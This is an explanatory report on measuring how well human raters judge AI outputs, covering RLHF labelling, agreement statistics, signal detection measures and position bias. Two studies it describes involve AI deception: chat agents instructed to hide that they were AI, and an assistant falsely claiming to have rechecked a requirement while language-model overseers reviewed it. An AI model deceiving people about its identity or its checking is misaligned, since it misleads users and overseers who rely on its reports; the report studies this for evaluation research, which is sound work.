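# Measuring how well human raters judge AI outputs: sensitivity, bias and calibration

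## Raters, labels and the three things to measure

A rater is a person who judges an AI model's output, such as a chatbot's answer, a summary or a patch for a computer program. Research papers also call raters annotators, labelers or evaluators. Developers use raters' judgements to train and compare models, and organisations that use AI rely on raters to decide whether to accept a given output. These uses all depend on whether raters can tell a good output from a bad one, but the figures that developers usually publish about their raters are not enough to establish this.

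### Who rates, and in what form

The best-documented case is InstructGPT, an early one and a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built it with help from about 40 contractors. OpenAI found them through the freelancing site Upwork and the data firm Scale AI, and chose those who did well on a screening test.

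The trade has grown a great deal since. Mercor, a firm that recruits professionals to produce training data, says that about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese press report. One recruit, a former journalist, first wrote example answers and long lists of criteria for a good answer. On her next project she graded chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions, working until she had to sleep. Such work is in demand because a computer can test whether code runs, but no comparable test exists for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still lists preference selection and safety evaluation among its crowd workers' jobs.

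Ordinary users also rate AI outputs when they press a thumbs-up button. *compar:IA* (2026) documents a French government platform where members of the public type a question, read two anonymous answers side by side and vote for one, or react to single messages. People who use AI at work are effectively raters too. Claude Security, an Anthropic product, scans code and suggests patches for a person to review. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* covers set-ups in which the user approves steps while an AI agent (a model that carries out a multi-step task) is still working.

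In most of these judgements, the rater approves or rejects a single output, chooses the better of two, or gives a score. InstructGPT's contractors did all three. They answered yes-or-no questions about an output, such as whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice, and scored its overall quality from 1 to 7. They also ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise choices. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different raters. A pairwise choice avoids that problem, but a rater who faces two bad answers still has to pick one.

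### One label, from rater to model and back

A preference label is the record of a rater's choice between two outputs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, including one from a 20-year-old who wants tips before a date at the beach. In one machine-written summary, he is going on a date with a girl he met a few days ago. In another, he is cycling to the beach for his first ever date and is a bit nervous. If a rater picks the second, the label records the choice but not the reason, which might be accuracy, warmth or length. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) therefore treat a label as a record of a comparative judgement, not a direct measurement of quality.

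Stiennon and colleagues collected tens of thousands of such labels and used them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which output a rater would choose. Training adjusts it until the summaries that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The gap between two summaries' scores determines the predicted odds that a rater would prefer one to the other. The odds are even when the scores are equal, and with a gap of one point, raters should choose the higher-scoring summary about 73 times in 100.

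The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure shifts the language model towards whatever scored well, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used an early version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to teach programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Non-experts chose between two short clips of behaviour at a time, and they gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment.

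The reward model extends a limited set of human choices to outputs that nobody has read. This reduces the labelling needed, which makes the method attractive, but it also spreads raters' mistakes to those outputs. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train directly on the labels without a reward model. These methods therefore still depend on raters.

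After training, raters judge whether it worked. In InstructGPT's case, they preferred the largest version's outputs to those of its predecessor, GPT-3, 85% of the time. But the raters who did the main evaluations had also supplied the training labels. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), had called that practice "perilous", because a high score from the same people shows only that the model fits their judgements, which may miss what matters. Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this by hiring a second group who had labelled no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not simply fitted the quirks of the original 40 raters, though the check could not reveal a weakness that both groups shared.

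Finally, after the model is deployed, someone approves its summary or patch or sends it back. By then, a rater who cannot spot invented facts may already have let them through in both training and evaluation.

### What percent correct and agreement leave out

Coyne explains that developers check raters mainly by comparing their labels with "gold" labels that the designers wrote themselves, or by comparing raters with one another. For instance, OpenAI applied a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with its own researchers when it selected InstructGPT's labelers.

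A gold label is only as reliable as the person who wrote it. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other on 73% of summary comparisons, slightly less than the 77% on which labelers agreed with researchers. On material like that, a researcher's label is just another opinion. A firmer standard is a known-answer item, whose correct judgement somebody has established independently of the raters under test. An example is a program in which an engineer has planted a bug.

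With known-answer items, the obvious measure is the percentage of verdicts that are correct. Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, check the same 100 outputs, of which 95 are sound and 5 are flawed. Ana approves everything. Ben flags four of the flawed outputs and, by mistake, ten sound ones.

| Reviewer | Flawed outputs flagged (of 5) | Sound outputs flagged (of 95) | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
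| Ana | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Ben | 4 | 10 | 89 |

Ana has the better score, but she detected no flaws. She could have scored 95% without opening a single file, because her score depends on the share of outputs that are flawed. If half the outputs were flawed, she would score 50% by rating them the same way.

Chance is the accuracy a rater reaches without using the content of the outputs. For a choice between two outputs, it is 50%. For approving and rejecting, it depends on the pile and on the rater's habits. On Ana's pile, a rater who tossed a coin would be right about 50% of the time, and one who approved everything would be right 95% of the time. The reliable sign that a reviewer is at chance is that they flag flawed outputs at no higher a rate than sound ones.

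Agreement is easier to measure, since it requires no correct answers to compare against, and developers report it often. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed 72.6% of the time. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) points out that two people choosing at random between two options will agree about half the time. An agreement rate of 72.6% is therefore a little less than halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for this by setting chance agreement to zero and perfect agreement to one.

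Correcting for chance can lower an agreement score drastically. Kraus and Kroll ran two automatic filters for controversial questions on a set of 7,795 questions and treated the filters as a pair of raters. The filters gave the same verdict on 87% of the questions. One filter flagged only 87 questions and the other 1,052, and two filters flagging at random at those rates would agree about 86% of the time, so kappa was only 0.09. Ana and a colleague with her habits would agree on all 100 outputs for much the same reason.

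Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, but not for agreement that comes from shared mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says common errors in preference data include longer answers seeming more helpful and raters preferring fluent wrong answers. If most raters have these biases, they will agree with each other and still be wrong. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that stressful working conditions could also bias many raters in the same direction, but they have not yet shown that this happens. Kraus and Kroll retell an older story about researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who worked hard to reach high agreement on a scheme for classifying television violence. They succeeded, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

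Raters may disagree because they want different things from a chatbot, so low agreement need not mean that they are bad raters. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) summarises a survey of 1,500 participants from 75 countries in which the ranking of models varied between groups and average scores hid the preferences of minorities. Other labels may express no preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without holding any opinion, or make one up on the spot from cues in the question. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

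Coyne makes a useful distinction between using raters to represent what a population likes and using them to detect something, such as a false statement or a breach of a written policy. Neither gold labels nor agreement is a fair test of raters in the first role. It makes sense to ask how well a rater tells flawed outputs from sound ones only in the second role, where raters can be right or wrong. Many real tasks mix the two. For example, a rater who picks the better of two medical answers may be judging both the facts and the bedside manner in a single choice.

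### Three questions about a rater

Percent correct combines several things that Ana's case helps separate. Her sensitivity is her ability to tell a flawed output from a sound one, and her 100 approvals provide no evidence that she has any. Her response bias is the way she leans when she is unsure, and she leans entirely towards approval. A colleague who rejected all 100 outputs would lean just as strongly towards rejection and would catch all five flaws, but would have shown no more sensitivity than Ana.

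Distinguishing sensitivity from bias matters in practice because the remedies differ. A manager can shift a rater's bias by changing the instructions or the penalties. But telling a rater who cannot see a flaw to be stricter will only make her reject more outputs, whether or not they have the flaw. Bias is also not always a fault. An airport baggage screener has good reason to search a suitcase on weak evidence, since an unnecessary search takes a few minutes and a missed bomb may destroy a plane.

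Calibration is how closely a rater's confidence matches her accuracy. If Ana says she is 95% sure of every verdict and is right 95% of the time, she is perfectly calibrated. But her confidence doesn't help anyone decide which of her approvals to check again, because she is just as sure of her wrong verdicts as of her right ones. A rater has metacognitive sensitivity, a separate property, if she is more confident in her right verdicts than in her wrong ones. She can have it and still be badly calibrated, for instance if she is too sure of every verdict but slightly less so when she is wrong.

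### Where the tools come from

Researchers worked out how to measure these things long before chatbots existed. Signal detection theory dates from the 1950s and grew out of engineering work on signals sent through noisy channels. It became a standard tool of psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive, and David Green and John Swets published its classic textbook in 1966. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of a person on a foggy street who hears what may be footsteps. Whether that person decides that someone is coming depends on how clear the evidence is and how much evidence they require. The theory estimates these two factors separately from the person's record of right and wrong answers. Researchers have since applied it to baggage screeners and to doctors reading medical images.

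Calibration research grew out of weather forecasting, where researchers can compare a forecaster's "70% chance of rain" forecasts with how often it rained on those days. Psychologists later applied the same test to people's confidence in their own answers. In 2012 Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau, who study metacognition (how people think about their own thinking), extended signal detection theory to confidence. Their method compares how well people judge whether their own verdicts are right with how well they judge the items themselves.

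Signal detection theory requires choosing what counts as the signal. In this report, the signal is a flawed output. A reviewer who flags a flawed output scores a hit, and one who flags a sound output raises a false alarm. Approving a flawed output is a miss, also called a wrong approval. Some papers treat "sound" as the positive result and call this same error a false positive. The meaning of "sensitivity" also varies. In medicine it means the hit rate alone, so the colleague who rejected all 100 outputs would have perfect sensitivity.

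## Sensitivity and response bias when raters approve or reject one output

### Two distributions and a threshold

Raters form an impression of whether an output is flawed as they read it. An unsupported figure raises their suspicion, and a citation that checks out lowers it. Signal detection theory treats the overall impression as a single number, the strength of the evidence that the output is flawed. Raters never report this number and may not be aware of it.

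The evidence a rater perceives varies from output to output because some flaws are more obvious than others, some sound answers contain an odd phrase that looks like a mistake, and the rater's attention varies. *Signal Detection Theory*, an encyclopedia entry (Wixted, 2026), traces this idea to Gustav Fechner's 1860 work on why people sometimes judge the lighter of two weights to be the heavier. Fechner proposed that random variation in the nervous system changes the sensation itself, so the lighter weight sometimes really does feel heavier. Similarly, a rater may reject a sound output because it looks flawed to her, not because she is guessing.

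The standard model assumes that the evidence from sound outputs follows a normal distribution. The evidence from flawed outputs follows another normal distribution of the same width, with its peak further towards "flawed" if the rater can tell the two kinds of output apart at all. The distributions overlap because an awkward but correct answer can look as suspicious as a well-hidden error. The rater sets a threshold, or criterion, and flags every output whose evidence exceeds it.

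The threshold divides the two curves into four outcomes. A flawed output is either flagged (a hit) or wrongly approved, and a sound output is either flagged (a false alarm) or correctly approved. Because the rater either flags or approves each output, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate determine the other two rates. Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, so a rater can catch more flaws while rejecting fewer sound outputs only if the curves move farther apart.

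A test therefore has to include outputs of both kinds. Wixted describes testing only one kind as a surprisingly common mistake in published research.

### Calculating d′ and c

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. Nobody can observe the curves directly, but the hit rate and false-alarm rate show where the threshold cuts each one. The function z converts each rate into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Spreadsheets have a built-in function for z.

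Suppose a rater flags 84% of flawed outputs and 16% of sound ones. Her threshold must lie one standard deviation below the peak for flawed outputs and one above the peak for sound outputs, which puts the peaks two standard deviations apart. In general:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The criterion c is the signed distance of the threshold from the point where the curves cross. It is zero when the threshold is at that point, negative for a rater biased towards flagging and positive for one biased towards approving.

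The table shows three raters who each check 100 flawed and 100 sound outputs. The last column gives the area under the ROC curve, another measure of sensitivity, explained below with graded ratings.

| Rater | Flawed outputs flagged | Sound outputs flagged | Accuracy | d′ | c | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | 70% | 1.05 | 0 | 0.77 |
| B | 95 | 55 | 70% | 1.52 | −0.89 | 0.86 |
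| C | 20 | 20 | 50% | 0 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

For Rater A, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.30) is −0.52, so the sum is zero and the difference, calculated before rounding, is 1.05. For Rater B, the two z-scores are 1.64 and 0.13. A and B are equally accurate. B is better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones, but loses this advantage by flagging more than half of the sound ones. If B moved to the neutral threshold, the model predicts 78 hits, 22 false alarms and an accuracy of 78%. If A adopted B's threshold, A would flag about 92 flawed and 64 sound outputs, and accuracy would fall to 64%. Rater C's flags are unrelated to whether an output is flawed.

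Accuracy can also mislead by differing between people whose sensitivity is about the same. Wixted compares two people who try to recognise faces they have seen before, both with a d′ of about 2. One recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old, and so is right 84% of the time. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but mistakes half of the new ones for old, and so is right only 74% of the time.

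Stanislaw and Todorov note in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999) that quality-control inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This usually happens because their threshold changes, so remedies meant to sharpen their perception would fail. A manager who sees raters' hit rates fall in the afternoon should check whether their false-alarm rates have fallen too. If both have fallen while d′ has held steady, the raters have become more willing to approve.

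Published values of c follow different conventions. Landy measures the threshold from the peak of the no-signal curve instead of from where the two curves cross. In one worked example, an observer detects 47 of 60 signals and raises 21 false alarms in 60 other trials. The threshold is 0.385 by Landy's convention and −0.20 by the one used here, so a reader who confuses the two could get the direction of the bias wrong. Other writers drop the minus sign from the formula.

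Some papers report bias as β, the height of the signal curve divided by the height of the noise curve, both measured at the threshold. The natural logarithm of β equals c multiplied by d′, so when d′ is close to zero, β is close to its neutral value of 1, however strongly the rater leans toward approving or rejecting. Rater C, who approves 80% of everything, has a β of exactly 1. Stanislaw and Todorov report that many authors now recommend c, which does not change with d′ in this way.

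### Graded ratings and the ROC curve

A single hit rate and false-alarm rate describe a rater at one threshold. A scale with several grades shows what would happen at others. Suppose Rater A goes through the 200 outputs again and gives each one of four grades:

| Grade | Flawed outputs | Sound outputs | Hit rate if this grade or worse counts as a flag | False-alarm rate on the same rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
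| Surely flawed | 41 | 10 | 41% | 10% |
| Probably flawed | 29 | 20 | 70% | 30% |
| Probably sound | 20 | 29 | 90% | 59% |
| Surely sound | 10 | 41 | 100% | 100% |

Four grades provide three usable thresholds, because the last row counts every output as flagged. Plotting hit rate against false-alarm rate at each threshold gives three points on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. d′ is about 1.05 at all three, as the model predicts for a rater whose sensitivity is fixed and whose threshold moves. A rater at chance produces a diagonal line from the bottom left to the top right. A more sensitive rater produces a curve that bulges further towards the top left corner, where the hit rate is high and the false-alarm rate is low.

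The area under the curve sums this up in one number, from 0.5 at chance to 1 for perfect separation. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen flawed output looks more suspicious to the rater than a randomly chosen sound one, which connects it to the pairwise choices that raters also make. Under the equal-variance model:

area = Φ(d′ / √2)

Φ is the inverse of z and converts standard deviations back into a proportion. The area is Φ(d′/√2), so d′ = √2 × z(area). For Rater A, d′/√2 is 0.74, so the area is Φ(0.74) = 0.77.

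Analysts sometimes join the points with straight lines and measure the area beneath them. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that this generally underestimates the area, because the true curve bows out above the lines. With Rater A's three points, it gives 0.75 instead of 0.77, and the shortfall grows with fewer grades.

### Rates of 0% or 100%, and the standard error

A rater who catches every flawed output has a hit rate of 100%, and z(1) is infinite. A false-alarm rate of zero causes the same problem. Such results usually reflect a short test rather than a perfect rater, so analysts adjust the counts before calculating d′. The log-linear correction adds 0.5 to both the hit count and the false-alarm count, and 1 to both the number of flawed outputs and the number of sound outputs. An older rule changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number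 of outputs used to calculate the rate.

Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the rules by simulating observers with known sensitivity, 10,000 times for each combination of d′, threshold and test length. The log-linear correction usually came closer to the true d′, and its errors were always underestimates. The older rule could overestimate or underestimate d′, sometimes by a lot. For an observer with a true d′ of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 95%, its average estimate from tests of 100 trials was 0.56.

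The log-linear correction can give a misleading d′ when a test contains few flawed outputs. Ana, who approved all 5 flawed and all 95 sound outputs, has corrected flagging rates of 0.5/6 for flawed outputs and 0.5/96 for sound ones. These give her a d′ of about 1.2, although she flagged nothing. Stanislaw and Todorov note that when both rates are 0 or both are 1, most researchers take d′ to be zero. Using equal numbers of flawed and sound outputs removes the problem, because the correction then changes both of Ana's rates equally.

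Like any estimate from a sample, d′ has a standard error. A good approximation is the square root of the sum of two terms, one for each kind of output:

variance of d′ ≈ H(1 − H) / [n₁ φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [n₀ φ(z(F))²]

H and F are the hit and false-alarm rates, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of flawed and sound outputs, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at the given point. The standard error is about 0.19 for Rater A and 0.25 for Rater B. B's is larger because a hit rate of 95% is in the tail of the curve, where one extra miss changes z a lot. B's estimated sensitivity is 0.47 higher than A's, with a standard error of about 0.31 if their errors are independent, so 200 outputs per rater are not enough to firmly establish that B is more sensitive. Rater C's 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.4, so C may have a weak ability to tell flawed outputs from sound ones.

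Ben flagged 4 of 5 flawed outputs and 10 of 95 sound ones. This gives a high d′ of 2.1, but its standard error is about 0.66. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from having only five flawed outputs, so adding more sound ones would barely reduce it.

Regression software can produce the same figures directly. *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (Vuorre, 2017) shows that d′ is the slope of a probit regression that predicts each verdict from whether the signal was present. If the analyst codes the two kinds of item as −½ and +½, the intercept is −c. For one participant who judged 300 words as old or new, the regression gave a d′ of 1.38 with a standard error of 0.15. Vuorre also fits a single model to all 48 participants, which pulls extreme individual estimates towards the group average. This is useful when some raters have judged only a few outputs.

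### When the equal-variance model misleads

The assumption most likely to fail is that the two curves have the same width. Flawed outputs may vary more than sound ones, since a batch can include both obvious errors and nearly invisible ones. Suppose the evidence from sound outputs has a standard deviation of 1, and the evidence from flawed outputs is centred 1.5 units higher with a standard deviation of 1.5. A rater who puts the threshold at the peak for sound outputs flags 84% of the flawed ones and 50% of the sound ones, for a d′ of 1.0. If she moves it to the peak for flawed outputs, she flags 50% of the flawed ones and 7% of the sound ones, and d′ rises to 1.5 even though she is no better at telling the outputs apart.

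One pair of rates cannot reveal this problem, but graded ratings can. The analyst converts each hit rate and false-alarm rate with z and plots the results. If the bell curves fit, the points fall on a straight line whose slope, s, is the standard deviation for sound outputs divided by the one for flawed outputs. Equal widths give a slope of 1. The rater in the example has a slope of 0.67. A version of d′ that allows for unequal widths is:

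dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

It comes to 1.18 at both of her thresholds, and Φ(dₐ / √2) gives the area under the curve as before.

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, gives about 0.80 as the typical slope when people try to recognise things they have seen before. Cacioli also treated three small language models as observers of their own answers and found slopes mostly between 0.5 and 0.9. Neither figure comes from people rating AI outputs, so an evaluator can't simply reuse either one. The paper's printed formula for dₐ multiplies the hit-rate term by s, which is wrong under the paper's definition of s but would be right if s were the inverse ratio.

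The slope s can change a comparison between raters. B's lead over A in the earlier example, 0.47, grows to 0.66 if s is 0.8 and shrinks to 0.27 if s is 1.25, which would mean that sound outputs vary more. The slope affects the comparison much less when two raters have similar thresholds.

Pooling raters with different biases creates a different error, because it lowers the measured d′. Suppose two raters both have a d′ of 2, but one leans strongly towards flagging (c = −1) and the other equally towards approval (c = 1). Their combined verdicts give a hit rate of 74% and a false-alarm rate of 26%, for a d′ of only 1.28. Stanislaw and Todorov advise combining data only from people with comparable sensitivity and bias. A single rater's measured d′ similarly falls if her threshold shifts during a session, and Landy cites experiments in which observers' thresholds did drift.

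A rater's d′ is specific to the set of outputs tested. Someone who catches every arithmetic error but misses every invented citation will have a high or low d′ depending on which flaws the test contains.

### People judging whether a teammate is an AI

*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used these measures to test whether people can recognise an AI in conversation. The researchers put 786 people into three-member text chats. Each group spent ten minutes ranking items for winter survival, debating a dilemma about self-driving cars or inventing a film plot. In some groups, one or two members were AI agents instructed to write casually and never reveal what they were. The researchers did not tell participants that AI agents might take part. Afterwards, each participant labelled both teammates "Human",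 "AI" or "Not sure", which produced 685 judgements of agents and 887 of people.

The signal is an AI teammate, so a hit means calling an AI teammate an AI. The hit rate was 31.7% and the false-alarm rate was 27.6%, which gives a d′ of 0.117 (95% interval −0.007 to 0.257). Even the top of that interval corresponds to an area under the curve of only 0.57. The type of task made no reliable difference.

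A statistical model that used features of the chats, such as word choice and reply times, identified the agent in 95.3% of the mixed groups it was tested on, where chance was one in three. Participants relied more on signs such as quick replies or a scripted tone, which were only weakly related to who was an AI. A low d′ can therefore mean that people are using the wrong evidence even though useful evidence is available.

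The rates published by Yan and colleagues give a c of about 0.54, which means the participants leaned substantially towards answering "human". Yan and colleagues call this tendency slight because β was 1.065, but β could hardly have been far from 1 with d′ so small. Part of the lean comes from the "Not sure" answers, about 16% of the total, which the published rates count as failures to say "AI". Without them, c is about 0.37 and d′ is still about 0.12.

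The data do not support the paper's further conclusion that participants were uniformly poor at the task, which it bases on individual d′ scores clustering around zero. Each person made only two judgements, and after the log-linear correction someone who judged one agent and one human could score only −1.35, 0 or 1.35. Scores this coarse cannot rule out a minority of good detectors. Participants also rated agents 5.10 on average and people 5.40 on a seven-point scale of humanness, a statistically significant difference that hints at some ability to tell them apart. Recognising an AI is a different task from finding an error in its work, so the study's d′ does not estimate how well raters find errors.

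### Language models reviewing recommendations

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit in which five language models served as the reviewers, or overseers. Its main finding concerns bias. The researchers tested no people on these tasks, so the audit illustrates the measures but is not evidence about human raters.

Each of 19 tasks asked for a restaurant that met several requirements, such as a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The overseer saw the candidate restaurants, some customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation, which was either correct or broke exactly one requirement. The reviews always included one that exposed the flaw. The researchers varied how much the assistant said about its own checking, from nothing to a step-by-step account in which it falsely claimed to have rechecked the broken requirement.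 They also varied whether each review named the restaurant it described. Three runs of every combination gave 4,551 usable judgements.

These are the combined results for all five overseers when the reviews carried no restaurant names:

| Account of checking | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 75% | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
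| Detailed | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with a false recheck | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Longer accounts led the overseers to reject more correct recommendations, but did not lead them to miss flaws. In the most affected model, Alibaba's qwen3-next-80b, wrongful rejections rose from 58% to 96%. They rose much less in two Claude Opus models from Anthropic, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

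In about 60% of the wrongful rejections, the overseer's stated reason was that it could not tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the restaurants' names eliminated that reason and cut qwen3-next-80b's wrongful rejection rate under the longest account from 96% to 65%. But even with the names, the model's wrongful rejection rate rose from 25% to 65% as the account got longer.

Chen and colleagues attribute the whole fall in accuracy to a shift in the threshold, with sensitivity unchanged. The rise in false alarms is well supported, but because hit rates were at or near 100%, d′ and c depend heavily on the correction for extreme rates. The combined hit rate rose from 98.6% with no account to 100% with a detailed one, and this difference of about four verdicts produces more than half of the recorded change in c. For qwen3-next-80b alone, the published false-alarm rates and values of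 c imply that d′ fell from about 2.2 to about 0.7, although Chen and colleagues say it did not collapse.

The fall in d′ does not necessarily mean that the model stopped noticing flaws. Once an overseer flags every flawed recommendation, any further flags must fall on sound ones, which lowers the calculated d′. Across all five overseers, 98% of the hits named the requirement that the recommendation had broken, so the models were not rejecting blindly. Using flaws hard enough for overseers to miss some would bring the hit rate below 100% and allow a proper test of whether the accounts affect sensitivity.

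## Sensitivity and response bias when raters compare two outputs

Most preference labels are forced choices, in which the rater sees two outputs and has to name the better one. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes binary labels as the standard setup. Training a reward model requires only a winner and a loser for each pair. The format also removes the threshold for approval, because even a rater who would approve every output on its own has to choose one from each pair.

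An experiment on vision shows why asking people to choose between two options helps. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) flashed an unexpected red line on a screen while people were judging the arms of a cross. Of 374 people, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. When those 107 were then asked whether the line had been on the left or the right, 63.6% chose the correct side. People were cautious about saying yes, so the yes-or-no question had understated their sensitivity.

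### Accuracy on pairs and on single outputs

Suppose each pair contains one flawed output and one sound one. The rater judges how suspicious each looks and chooses the less suspicious one. She makes a mistake only when random variation makes the sound output look more suspicious than the flawed one.

On average, the flawed output looks more suspicious by d′. Each impression has a standard deviation of 1, and the variances of independent quantities add up, so the difference between the two impressions has a standard deviation of √2. The probability that the difference points the right way is therefore:

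proportion correct = Φ(d′ / √2)

This is also the formula for the area under the ROC curve. When a rater judges single outputs, half of them flawed, a neutral threshold is d′/2 from each peak and the proportion correct is Φ(d′/2). The same rater therefore scores higher on pairs:

| d′ | Correct on single outputs | Correct on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% |
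| 1.5 | 77% | 86% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% |

A team that switches from approving or rejecting single outputs to comparing pairs will see its scores rise even if its raters are no better at spotting flaws. Converting both scores to d′ makes them comparable in theory. For an unbiased rater comparing two outputs, d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct). Landy also defines a forced-choice d′ that is √2 times as large, so readers need to check which version a paper uses.

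The conversion assumes that the rater's impressions of the two outputs vary independently, which may not hold when both answer the same prompt. A rater who finds the topic confusing may find both answers suspicious, but this shared suspicion cancels out when she compares them. If the impressions have a correlation of 0.5, their difference has a standard deviation of 1 instead of √2, and a rater with a d′ of 1 gets 84% of pairs right.

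*Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures* (Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney, 2008) re-analysed 17 perception experiments and reported a new one. It found little evidence that forced choice is unbiased or leaves sensitivity unchanged, and the √2 relation did not hold in the new experiment. An organisation that needs people to approve or reject single outputs should therefore test them on that task rather than infer their ability from comparisons.

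### Position bias

A rater has a position bias if she needs less evidence to choose one position than the other. She still compares the two impressions, but her criterion for the difference between them is no longer zero. To measure the bias, let H be the share of pairs in which she chooses the first output when the first is better, and F the share in which she chooses the first when the second is better. Then:

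d′ = [z(H) − z(F)] / √2

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A negative c means the rater leans towards the first position. Treating "second is better" as the signal would reverse the sign of c and leave d′ unchanged.

Suppose Mia compares an old chatbot's answers with a new one's, and the new answer is better in every pair. In the first 100 pairs, the new answer comes first, and she chooses it 88 times. In another 100 pairs of similar difficulty, the new answer comes second, and she chooses it only 60 times. She therefore chooses the first answer 88% of the time when it is better (H) and 40% of the time when it is worse (F), which gives a d′ of 1.01 and a c of −0.46.

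When both orders are used equally often, Mia is right 74% of the time, slightly less than the 76% she would reach with no bias. But the new chatbot would have appeared to win 88% of the time if her manager had always shown its answers first, and 60% if they had always come second. The bias matters most when the answers are close in quality. If they were equally good, Mia would choose the first one about 68% of the time.

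Her manager could have found the bias without knowing which answers were better. If the order is balanced or randomised, an unbiased rater should choose the first answer about half the time, but Mia chose it in 128 of 200 pairs. This check doesn't measure her sensitivity, because a rater who chose at random would also pass it.

People show position bias in other settings. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) examines a question-and-answer site that in 2009 began to shuffle answers with equal scores instead of listing them by age. Users were up to 30% more likely to choose an older answer when it came first than when the order was random. In *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018), a study of an online labour market, raters chose among six descriptions shown in random order. They picked the first one 25.2% of the time, compared with the 16.7%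 expected if position had no effect.

Some of those raters may not have read the options, while others may have stopped at the first one that seemed to fit. In *The effects of weak versus strong relational judgments on response bias*, Jou, Flores and colleagues (2016) found that people taking memory tests sometimes used a similar shortcut, choosing the left-hand item because they recognised it, without properly comparing it with the other.

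None of these people were rating AI outputs, so the effects may differ in size for people who do. AI models can show a large position bias when they judge AI outputs. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each judged 1,200 pairs in both orders. When they had to choose a winner, reversing the order changed which summary won in 24% of pairs for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b and in up to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that this bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality, which is consistent with the arithmetic for Mia.

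### Ties and "no preference"

Many rating interfaces let people declare a tie. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models ties with two cutoffs on a scale of preference. A rater chooses one answer if her preference falls above the upper cutoff, the other if it falls below the lower cutoff, and declares a tie if it falls in between. The distance between the cutoffs reflects response bias. Two raters can be equally good at telling answers apart, yet one may declare far more ties because she wants a clearer difference before choosing.

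A draw is weak evidence that two models are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Roughly 30–40% of the votes were draws. Draws were about 35% more likely on very easy questions and on highly objective ones, but they were almost as likely between models with very different ratings as between models with similar ones. Leaving the ratings unchanged after a draw improved predictions of later votes by 0.5–3% on average, depending on the rating system.

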